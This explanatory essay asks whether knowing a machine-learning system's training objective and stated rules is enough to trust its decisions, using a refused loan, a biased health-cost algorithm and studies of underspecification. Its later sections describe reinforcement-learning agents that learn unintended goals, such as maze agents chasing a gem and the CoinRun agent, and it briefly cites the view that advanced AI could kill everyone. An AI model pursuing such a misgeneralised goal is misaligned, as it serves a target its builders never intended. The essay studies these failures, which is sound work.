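# Is knowing a system's rules enough to trust its decisions?

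## What does it mean to know a system's rules?

A machine-learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from instructions written by a programmer. Lenders use such systems to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals use them to read scans, and the language models behind chatbots are machine-learning systems too. Many of them are opaque, meaning that a person cannot survey or follow the steps that lead from an input to a decision. Some writers hold that this matters less than it seems, because it may be enough to know what the builders trained a system to achieve, how they trained it and which rules they mean it to follow. But "knowing the rules" can mean several kinds of knowledge, which a single decision can illustrate.

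### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a $10,000 loan. The bank's scoring model estimates a 14 per cent chance that she will default, and the bank refuses everyone above 10 per cent, so it sends her a refusal letter. If she asks why, the bank could tell her four things.

It could tell her what the builders trained the model to predict, and on what data. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, describe this for models they built at FinRegLab, a non-profit that tests new uses of financial data. Before some exclusions, their data covered 750,266 consumers who had opened a new credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. The models used credit-bureau records, bank-account histories or both, up to the month before the account opened. They predicted whether, within 12 months, the borrower would fall 90 days or more behind, go bankrupt or lose the collateral,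 or the lender would write off the debt.

The bank could also hand over the learned function, which the trained model uses to turn an applicant's data into a probability. Written out, this function would be a formula, possibly a very long one.

It could send her its stated rules, the published text that says how the system should behave. They might include the 10 per cent limit, a promise never to use race or religion, and a commitment to lend only what people can afford to repay.

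Or it could give her a reasoning trace, a record of the steps between her application and the refusal, with the input figures, the intermediate values and the final number. For a language model, the closest thing to this is the chain of thought, the text in which the model writes out steps before it answers. Researchers disagree about how accurate that text is.

Training, function and stated rules all count as rule knowledge, because they concern every applicant alike. Only the trace is about her.

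### From examples to a function

Training starts from a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights or parameters. In logistic regression, which lenders have used for decades, the formula is short. It multiplies each fact about the applicant (x₁, x₂ and so on) by a weight, adds the results to a constant b, and turns the total z into a probability p:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

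The weights start at more or less arbitrary values, so the first predictions are bad. The builders measure how bad with a training objective, the quantity that training pushes the system to increase or decrease. A common choice for yes-or-no outcomes is the log loss. If p is the predicted probability of default, the loss is −ln p for a borrower who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for one who repaid, and the builders average it over all the borrowers in the data. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what happened.

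An update rule then adjusts the model's numbers. A common one moves each number a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. A toy model might have one input, the share of a credit limit that the borrower has used, with a weight of 1 and a constant of −2. For a past borrower who had used 90 per cent of her limit and defaulted, z is −1.1 and p is about 25 per cent. With a step size of 0.1, one update raises the weight to about 1.07 and the constant to about −1.92, which raises p for the same borrower to about 28 per cent. The computer repeats this many times over the whole set of borrowers, until the loss stops falling.

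The builders chose the training procedure, which consists of the objective, the data, the form of the formula (its architecture), the update rule and the order of the training stages. Training produced the learned function, whose final weights nobody chose.

When an input has a single weight, anyone can read its effect. For example, the more of her credit limit a borrower uses, the higher her estimated risk. Zhao and Cochran explain that developers try to keep logistic models this easy to read by choosing few inputs and avoiding ones that overlap. Zhao and Cochran also built models with XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of the earlier ones. XGBoost can pick up intricate patterns among many inputs, but this also makes it hard to tell how any one input affects the result.

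Neural networks usually go further in this direction. They pass the inputs through layers of simple units. In the plainest design, each unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before it and puts the result through a fixed curve. The home-equity loan data described in *Chapter 7 Heloc credits* has 23 predictors for each applicant. A network with two layers of 100 units would need 12,601 numbers to process them: 2,400 for the first layer, 10,100 for the second and 101 for the output. That is tiny compared with the functions described in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019), whose internal state consists of millions of interdependent values. The interdependence makes such functions as hard to understand as the quantity does. Even in the small network, none of the numbers need stand for missed payments. What each one contributes depends on the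 others, and nothing in the log loss favours an arrangement that a person could easily read.

### Three kinds of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computational system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules the system uses to turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. She argues that a system can have any one of these without the others.

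The bank's four answers do not fit neatly into Creel's scheme. Creel notes that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. An applicant who hears about the training objective and the update rule gains functional transparency about the learning algorithm, but not yet about the learned algorithm.

Run transparency covers facts about the data. Creel's example is a risk score that predicts reoffending from a person's prior arrests. If police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crimes, the score reflects that bias. Nobody will find the bias by reading the algorithm or the code, because finding it requires knowing how the data were produced.

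The learned function is the difficult item because a person can have it without knowing it. Creel observes that someone with all the weights of a smallish network and a new image could trace the response of every unit and so predict how the network will classify the image. That person would still not know why the network gets the image right, or how much each unit contributed, and so would lack functional transparency despite having access to the code. Similarly, the bank could print all 12,601 numbers without helping the applicant understand any more than before.

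A trace of her own case presents a similar problem, because she could check the complete arithmetic of the refusal line by line and still not understand it. Even an intelligible trace would show only how the model arrived at 14 per cent for this woman, not how it will treat the next applicant. Creel objects to definitions of transparency that require only one followable path from input to output, because in some programs the only such path might lead straight to an error message.

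The scheme does not include stated rules, which describe how the system ought to behave. An auditor would use knowledge of the algorithm, the code or the run to check them. The 10 per cent limit is easy to check, because a programmer can write it as a single line of code and an auditor can compare that line with the published text. The commitment to lend only what people can afford is harder to check, because no line of code or group of weights has to correspond to it.

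### A rule short enough to read

All of these difficulties arise only when the function is long. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) prints a complete model that predicts whether police will arrest a person within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

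This could pass for a probation officer's rule of thumb, but an algorithm learned it from data. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present the algorithm, CORELS, which searches lists of if-then rules for the one with the lowest value of

(share of training cases that the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in the list)

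and issues a certificate that no other list in the search space does better. The number λ sets a price on length. At λ = 0.01, a further rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, Rudin reports, the three rules are as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use and that takes more than 130 factors.

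Suppose the model predicts that a 22-year-old with two prior offences will be arrested. It does so because of his age and record, and there is nothing more to learn about how it reached that prediction. He can check both facts. He can also see that the prediction would have been the opposite if he were 24 with the same record, and he can argue that two years should not matter so much. Knowing the rule here means knowing the reasoning in every case, so the question of whether rules can stand in for reasoning does not arise.

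Angelino and colleagues caution that their models are predictive, not causal, and unsuitable for making policy. The three conditions explain the model's forecast but not why police arrest young men. A short rule could be based on the skewed arrest records that concern Creel as easily as a long one could.

Rudin argues that simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, and she has not yet met a high-stakes problem that required a black box. If that holds for credit, the bank should replace its model with a readable one, which would make the applicant's question easy to answer. But Zhao and Cochran credit XGBoost's flexibility with greater accuracy, so a lender may lose accuracy by switching. The case for complexity is stronger with images. Rudin grants that deep learning (networks of many layers) brought major gains there,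 although she thinks builders can make even those networks partly interpretable.

She also distinguishes functions too complicated for anyone to understand from functions that their owners keep secret. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS is only secret, and people could understand it if the company published it. Publishing the 12,601 numbers would not help people understand them, and the doubt about the value of knowing a system's rules concerns functions of that kind.

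### Trusting a decision and answering for it

One reason the applicant might ask why is that she doubts the refusal was right. To trust a decision is to be confident that it is correct. In her case, that means being confident that 14 per cent is a sound estimate and that people with records like hers do default about that often. Her own case cannot test the estimate, because the bank refused her the loan and will never see whether she would have repaid it.

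She may also accept the estimate but still want someone to answer for how the bank used it. Mittelstadt and colleagues distinguish the concerns of a system's builders, who ask whether it works as intended, from those of the person it evaluates, who is more likely to ask whether she was treated fairly and what she could do differently next time. A low error rate is evidence that the system works as intended, but it does little to answer her questions.

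Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He argues that the possibility of consequences, even if no one imposes them, distinguishes accountability from merely providing information. He also denies that transparency is sufficient for accountability, because a bank could publish every detail of its model without any particular body having to examine them. Similarly, Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, warn that people sometimes mistake being able to see a computational system for being able to know how it works and govern it.

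Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but his definition fits the loan well enough. The actor is the bank, since a scoring model cannot owe anybody a justification or pay a fine. The forum might be a regulator, an ombudsman or a court, and some laws impose their own duties to explain. The loan also raises what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, because a credit bureau supplied the records, an outside firm may have built the model, and a committee set the limit at 10 per cent. One remedy he describes is to hold the whole organisation to account without working out who contributed what. A forum could do that even if the bank's staff had no idea how the model weighed the application. It could not so easily waive the bank's obligation to explain and justify the decision, and it is an open question whether the bank would meet that obligation by describing its lending policy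 and how it trained the model.

Trust and accountability therefore don't always occur together. A lender with an excellent model may answer to nobody, while one with a poor model may have to justify and pay for every mistake. Knowing the rules might be enough for trust but not for accountability, or the reverse. The strongest form of the claim is that knowing a system's training procedure and stated rules is enough both to trust its decision and to hold someone answerable for it, even when nobody can follow how the system reached it.

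## Why might the rules be enough?

### Governing what a system optimises

One argument that the rules might be enough is that making a model explainable can make it less useful. David Weinberger, a writer and senior researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made this argument in a 2018 *Wired* op-ed, *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency*, and in a longer version that Quartz quoted. People who build a model by hand use few enough variables for a human mind to follow. Machine learning can produce models that predict medical conditions accurately but that nobody can reduce to that size. Builders would have to simplify such a model to make it explainable, and Weinberger thinks it would lose the complexity and nuance that made it worth using.

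He would rather have society decide what builders should optimise for and then judge the system by its overall results. Voters and regulators can argue about whether a self-driving car should favour speed or safety, or whether it should save one person if two others die as a result, without knowing how a neural network works. Companies can then optimise for the answer. The system will still make mistakes, but on this view people should look for patterns in the mistakes instead of analysing each one.

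The bank's 10 per cent limit shows how this could work. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $9,000 when she defaults. If p is the probability of default, lending pays on average when

(1 − p) × 1,000 > p × 9,000

which is true when p is below 10 per cent. Now suppose a regulator makes the bank count a further $500 of benefit to every borrower who repays. The limit rises to 1,500 / 10,500, or about 14.3 per cent, and the woman with an estimated risk of 14 per cent gets her loan. Anyone can debate whether the bank should count the borrower's benefit, and the debate doesn't depend on how the model arrived at 14 per cent.

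The economist Diane Coyle and the computer scientist Adrian Weller suggest in *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges* (2020) that having to make objectives explicit may also expose policy trade-offs that were previously hidden. A loan officer who goes by instinct never has to say how much a borrower's benefit is worth, but someone who sets the cutoff for a scoring model can calculate that value in dollars.

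Rudin objects that a simple model is often about as accurate as a complex one on data like the bank's. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, welcome simple models where builders can find them, but point out that with text or images an equally good simple model is hard to find and may not exist.

A builder could also keep the complex model and add a second program to explain its decisions. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model that gives the same answer as the original in a single case. Babic and colleagues object that a linear model can match a complex one in one case but not in every case, so the factors LIME reports to one refused applicant may not apply to the next. They call such an explanation a rationalisation. But LIME leaves the original model as accurate as before, so Weinberger's warning about lost accuracy applies only when someone insists that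 the model making the decisions be simple.

### Understanding a system through its design

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll thinks "black box" is the wrong description. In *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), he argues that critics look for understanding in a system's machinery when they could find it in the decisions of the people who built and deployed it. Those people must have had some reason to think the system was fit for its purpose, and others can examine that reason.

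He describes two ways to understand a system, named after terms from logic. An intensional definition of a set gives the rule for belonging to it, while an extensional definition lists the members. Intensional understanding of a system means knowing what its builders designed it to do, how they designed it and why they chose that design over others. An examiner could ask the bank who decided to predict default within 12 months, which alternatives they considered and how they know that the model meets its requirements. Extensional understanding comes from measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll's example is a review of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the score wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

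Kroll therefore wants policy to require that builders record their assumptions and choices and test the system against the world, instead of explaining each thing it does. He worries that a wrong answer can come with an explanation too, which may convince people who are inclined to believe machines. Even a true explanation may not justify a decision. Kroll imagines a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers because good clothes go with higher incomes. The bank could truthfully tell an applicant that her coat counted against her, but a lender shouldn't be judging coats, because good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and borrowers could dress up to fool the model. Kroll expects a competent review to reject such a model before anyone uses it.

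Much of the objection to this argument comes from Kroll's own concessions. He grants that the people who need information about a system's design generally can't get it, and that audits aren't guaranteed to uncover how a program works. He also says that builders too often apply machine learning to data without considering what the results should capture, and he calls this malpractice. His argument therefore shows that builders could make their systems understandable in his sense, but not that they have.

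Builders are also limited in what they can specify. Kroll holds that if a specification properly reflects a system's goals, showing that the system meets it also shows that the system is fit for purpose. Aircraft engineers can work this way, for example by requiring that a pilot's control always moves a certain surface on the plane and fitting several actuators in case one fails. The builders of a learned function specify its training objective and then test the result on a sample of cases, but nobody writes a comparable specification for every part of the function.

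Kroll recommends continuing to measure a system after release, because changes in the world can invalidate its assumptions. He compares builders to doctors, whom society can punish for careless practice even though they cannot foresee every outcome. This answers the question of accountability better than the question of trust. A regulator can penalise a bank for poor testing even if nobody could have foreseen a particular error, but the applicant still has to decide whether to believe the 14 per cent figure.

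### A short recipe and a long result

Kroll's approach depends on a system's construction being easier to understand than the finished product, and there is good reason to think this is true of neural networks. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, and that students learn in ordinary courses what such code does. Researchers can inspect all of the trained network's millions of weights, but Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who feels able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

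They explain the difference by compressibility, meaning how far you can shorten a description before it stops working. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go at a high level, although people have long tried to write them in books. Networks that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, are hard to compress below about 100,000 numbers, and people can't understand even the compressed versions.

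Lillicrap and Kording trace this to the world that the networks learn about. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. Nobody could derive such facts from a general principle, so a system that uses them has to store them in some form. The code can be short because the facts come from the data. The code is also more useful to anyone who wants to build something new. Someone who understands the architecture, the objective and the update rule can adapt them to another problem, but can do little with the weights alone except repeat the original task.

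Lillicrap and Kording were advising neuroscientists to study how brains learn instead of trying to read what their connections mean. They were not arguing that a network's decisions can be trusted. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, think this sort of knowledge is at the wrong level of description. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare it to using quantum fields to explain a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. The explanation might be true, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to know how the gears work. In the same way, they argue, a person could know all about the weights and how training adjusts them and still be baffled when the system does something its builders never intended.

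They also give an example of the kind of description they think is missing. Language models once commonly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, examined which positions inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, were most active as it gave this answer. Some of the most active positions usually responded to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model answered correctly. The objective and the update rule contain nothing about Bible verses, so a person who knew only the objective and the rule could not have found the cause.

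Lillicrap and Kording consider whether a useful middle level of description might exist, as when physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every atom. But gas atoms are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique, and Lillicrap and Kording doubt that any compact description could perform tasks as complicated as a brain's. The Transluce result is some evidence against this pessimism, although finding the cause of one error is much less than describing a whole model. If the pessimists are right, the training procedure may be the best thing to understand about a network. Understanding it could still be too little to justify trusting a particular decision, especially since the part that fits into 100 lines leaves out the data, which supplies most of the information.

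### People are opaque too

People trust one another without being able to read each other's brains, and some writers think we should treat machines the same way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made this comparison at a conference in Geneva in May 2024. The journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him whether not understanding what happens inside his company's models was a reason to stop releasing more powerful ones. According to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Altman replied that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron either, yet people know that he can follow rules and can ask him to explain his thinking. Altman added that the models' behaviour was "extremely well characterized", but admitted that OpenAI had not solved the problem of understanding them from the inside.

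The comparison assumes that people know which rules the machine follows. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, partly agrees with Altman but replies that a policy decision, not any mystery in the mathematics, kept people outside the industry from knowing the rules. Companies could publish their training data, their criteria for assessing it and their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives along with the user's message. Salvaggio attributes the distinctive character of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to one line of plain English in its hidden prompt. Companies could meet his complaint by publishing more, so it is an objection to their practice in June 2025, not to the principle.

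The philosopher John Zerilli has developed the comparison most fully. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), he, Knott and colleagues suspect that critics hold machines to a standard people do not meet. A human credit checker may rely heavily on the first few seconds of a meeting and on how much he likes the applicant, and people are often wrong about their own motives. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues have one explanation for this double standard. They think people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

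Zerilli and colleagues point out that people who ask an official for reasons expect a short justification, not an account of what happened in her brain. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which people make sense of behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to whoever produced it. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithmic decisions to work similarly, instead of describing the system's inner parts.

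The comparison with people is a good argument against demanding a complete trace of a decision, but not against the ordinary demand for reasons, so it supports the claim less than it might seem to. Zerilli and colleagues believe there should be a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, and disagree with others only about the form it should take. If a parole officer turned down a prisoner and would say only how she had been trained and which rulebook she used, she would not have given a reason for that refusal.

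In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill rejects the comparison on other grounds. He grants for the sake of argument that an opaque machine may be as transparent as a person, but denies that this makes it equally safe to rely on. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, and their hidden processes are much the same from one person to the next. AI systems change quickly and come from very different data and instructions, so their hidden processes could lead to disasters that no human would choose, or to new forms of discrimination that nobody knows to look for. Hill adds that if new kinds of humans appeared who varied as much and changed as fast, we should not entrust decisions to them either.

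Altman's remarks lend Hill some support. Later in the Geneva interview he said that he tries to think of AI as "an alien intelligence" and that people should not assume it thinks as they do. If so, people's ability to follow rules is weak evidence that a machine will follow them. A defender of the comparison could answer that a bank can test a fixed scoring model on thousands of old applications, which it could hardly ask a loan officer to work through. For a narrow system that does not change, its record on those tests might be reason enough to trust it, even without a shared human nature.

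### A fault that the objective revealed

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest evidence that knowing a training objective can be useful. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that offer patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so algorithms help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. The study examined one of the most widely used.

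Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the patients' later health and costs and, unusually, its training objective. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

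The algorithm was built to predict costs, and it did so well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8 for white patients. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the lower costs, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients. Whatever the causes, an algorithm that predicted costs accurately was bound to understate how ill Black patients were.

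To measure the effect of the bias, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The doctors had corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. The researchers calculated that the share would have been 18.3 per cent if enrolment had depended on the score and ignored race.

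The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The first predicted total cost, the second the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They tested the models on patients who were not in the training data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7 per cent under the chronic-conditions model. Knowing how the builders trained a model would therefore be of little use without also knowing what they trained it to predict.

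Researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients than on others with the same needs. An outsider who knew this, and knew that the model's target was cost, could have predicted the direction of the bias without seeing the weights. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether a model's target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. Measuring the size of the bias also takes data, though perhaps not much. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that its developers used to identify the least biased target with a sample of 1,024 patients.

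But people can know the objective and still miss the fault. Cost was a normal choice, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to measure accuracy when it evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional test of validity, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. Kroll could reply that the programme was supposed to find people who needed care, so a proper test would have compared the scores with need. That seems right, but then publishing an objective helps only if somebody is willing to question an assumption the whole industry shares.

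There is also no perfect objective to put in its place. Builders have to turn a vague aim into something they can count, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that there is no single, precise way to measure health. Even a count of chronic conditions can miss illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. The bank faces the same difficulty, because falling 90 days behind on a loan is only a rough sign that the borrower could not afford it. She might have been in a dispute with the lender or forgotten to pay.

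The health algorithm's objective revealed so much because the algorithm had learned it well. Knowing that an objective is bad gives people a reason to distrust a system, but they cannot conclude from a good objective that the system learned it. Suppose the hospital switched to a model trained to predict chronic conditions. An outsider who knew this could stop worrying about the gap between cost and need, but could not tell whether the model had learned to recognise signs of illness or, say, signs that a patient visits the doctor often. Either might predict well for the hospital's past patients, but a model that relied on signs of frequent visits would fail people who are ill and rarely seek care.

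### The case as a whole

Together, these arguments support the following case:

1. The builders of a system choose its training objective, the rest of its training procedure and its stated rules, and they can describe these choices in terms that outsiders understand.
2. Outsiders can use the descriptions to judge whether the builders chose well.
3. If the builders chose well and tested the system properly, the learned function will serve the objective and keep to the stated rules in the cases it meets in use.
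4. People have good reason to trust the decisions of a system that serves a good objective and keeps to good rules, even if nobody can follow its steps.
5. The people who chose the objective and the rules, and who judged the system fit for use, can explain and justify its decisions to others and face the consequences.
6. Society does not require human decision-makers to reveal the inner workings of their minds, and has no good reason to require more of machines.
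7. Therefore, knowing a system's training procedure and stated rules is enough both to trust its decisions and to hold someone answerable for them.

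## Does the training objective settle what was learned?

The third step, from a well-chosen objective to a learned function that serves it, is open to doubt. A training objective measures only how well a function does on the training cases. Many functions can do equally well on those cases but give different outputs on new ones.

### Counting the rules that fit

Take a bank that records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether she missed a payment in the past year, whether she uses more than half of her credit limit, and whether her oldest account is more than five years old. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible kinds of applicant. To keep the count simple, assume that applicants of the same kind always turn out the same way, and that the training data include six of the eight kinds. A rule that gets all six right can still predict either outcome for each of the other two, so four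 rules fit the data perfectly:

| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six kinds in the data | all correct | all correct | all correct | all correct |
| First missing kind | repays | repays | defaults | defaults |
| Second missing kind | repays | defaults | repays | defaults |

All four rules have the same training loss. An applicant of a kind missing from the training data could know the objective and read every training record, and still not know what the bank's rule predicts for her. Two of the four rules predict that she will repay, and two predict that she will default.

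Each kind of applicant missing from the data doubles the number of rules that fit. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 kinds of applicant. If the data cover 1,000 of them, or almost 98 per cent, 24 are missing and 2²⁴ rules fit, or about 16.8 million. Real data cover far less. If each of the 23 predictors in the home-equity data were a yes-or-no fact, there would be about 8.4 million kinds of applicant, and Zhao and Cochran's 750,266 borrowers could cover at most 9 per cent of them.

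### Plus and quus

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke published a puzzle, drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein's work, about the same gap. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies it to language models. In the puzzle, a person who has never added a number as large as 57 works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she may always have meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past sums fit both operations, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer instead of 5.

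Something like quus occurs in practice. Barman and colleagues found that language models added numbers almost perfectly up to the length used in training, but that their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Many of the six remedies the researchers examined extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but none removed the collapse. Someone who knew only that the builders had trained the models on correct sums would probably have expected them to keep adding correctly.

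Kripke's sceptic goes further. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) puts the sceptical conclusion as there seeming to be no fact about whether the person meant plus or quus. There is a fact about the bank's model. Its weights stay the same once training ends, so it makes a definite prediction for each of the 24 missing kinds, and anyone with access could run it 24 times and write the predictions down. The only difficulty is that a person can't work them out from the objective and the data. This is closer to David Hume's problem of how past cases can justify beliefs about new ones, the problem of induction, which Barman and colleagues distinguish from Kripke's puzzle. The difficulty is easier to solve when there are few possible inputs, but nobody can run a language model on every text that a user might type.

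### What narrows the choice

If training picked at random among the rules that fit the training data, machine learning would not work. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) show this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using the 128 possible combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs. They trained small neural networks on 64 combinations and tested them on the rest. About 18 billion billion rules fit the first 64 perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better on the other 64 than a coin toss. The networks did much better when the pattern to be learned was simple.

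The explanation that Mingard and colleagues give starts before training. If you fill a network with random weights, it is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. They measure the complexity K of a function f by how far a compression program can shorten the list of its outputs, and the probability P of getting f obeys a limit of roughly this form, where a and b are constants:

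P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones. The bias towards simple functions offsets the greater number of complicated ones.

The researchers then varied the spread of the starting weights while keeping the objective and the training cases the same. Networks with more widely spread weights also learned to fit all 64 training cases, but they made many more mistakes on simple patterns in the other 64. They still had a strong bias towards simple functions, but it wasn't strong enough to prevent these mistakes. Even with the narrower spread, 1,000 training runs from different random starts produced many different functions. When the true pattern was very complicated, both kinds of network did badly.

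The update rule also narrows the choice. In a simple example, the bank's model has one weight for missing a payment and another for paying a late fee. In the bank's data, the borrowers who missed a payment are the same ones who paid a late fee, and the model fits whenever the two weights add up to 2. Because the data never separate the two facts, an update rule that takes small steps in the direction that reduces error fastest changes both weights by the same amount. If both weights start at 0, they end at 1 and 1. If they start at 1 and 0, they end at 1.5 and 0.5. The two models give every past borrower the same score, but they score a new applicant differently if the applicant missed a payment and the lender waived the fee. The order of the data can also matter, because each round of training starts from the weights that the last one left.

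Researchers only partly understand these tendencies. For example, experiments have given different results on whether a system that learns to find an object goes by its colour or its shape. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a program that acts in an environment, to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. When they offered the agent a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Brown and Young (2026) also used mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, but they found that shape generally mattered more than colour, as earlier work on image-processing networks had found. The particular objects may account for the difference. One of Brown and Young's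 agents, which had learned to fetch a red diamond, strongly favoured red things and only weakly favoured diamonds. Someone who relied on the general tendency towards shape would have guessed wrong about both that agent and the one that learned to find the yellow line.

### Models that pass the same test

Builders don't usually rely on such tendencies alone. They also test the trained model on data they held back from training. According to learning theory, if they draw enough test cases at random, the model's average loss on them will be close to its average loss on further cases drawn in the same way. But as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization*, this guarantee applies only to the same measure of loss and the same distribution of cases. A self-driving system that learns to imitate people could lower its average loss by predicting slightly better how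 they steer on wide roads, while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. The guarantee also doesn't cover distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to train or test a system and those it meets in use.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that models with nearly identical test scores can perform differently on other data. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same photographs with the same code. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number a computer uses to generate the random choices in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's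 score on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on the altered ones.

The copies also made different mistakes. On average, two copies gave different answers on 16 per cent of the ordinary photographs, although they were almost equally accurate. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on 51 per cent. Copies of a larger model that was first trained on 300 million images disagreed less often, on 6 per cent of the ordinary photographs and 25 per cent of ObjectNet.

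The group found similar variation in models meant for practical use. Ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal scans varied more in accuracy on scans from a type of camera absent from the training data than on scans from familiar cameras. The group also trained 100 copies of a language model to judge how similar two sentences were, and all of them scored between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how closely each copy's associations between women and particular jobs followed the real share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Nobody could have told from the objective, the data or the test score whether a given copy relied heavily on gender.

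D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from faults that come from the data or the objective. They mention a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the data, so any copy that did well would have used them. An outsider who knew the data and the objective might foresee that fault, or foresee that a model of health costs would understate the needs of Black patients, but she could not foresee the effect of an arbitrary random number.

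### The agent that ran past the coin

The copies in those experiments mostly failed by becoming less accurate, but a system can also stay skilful and do the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the objective was exactly what the researchers wanted. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

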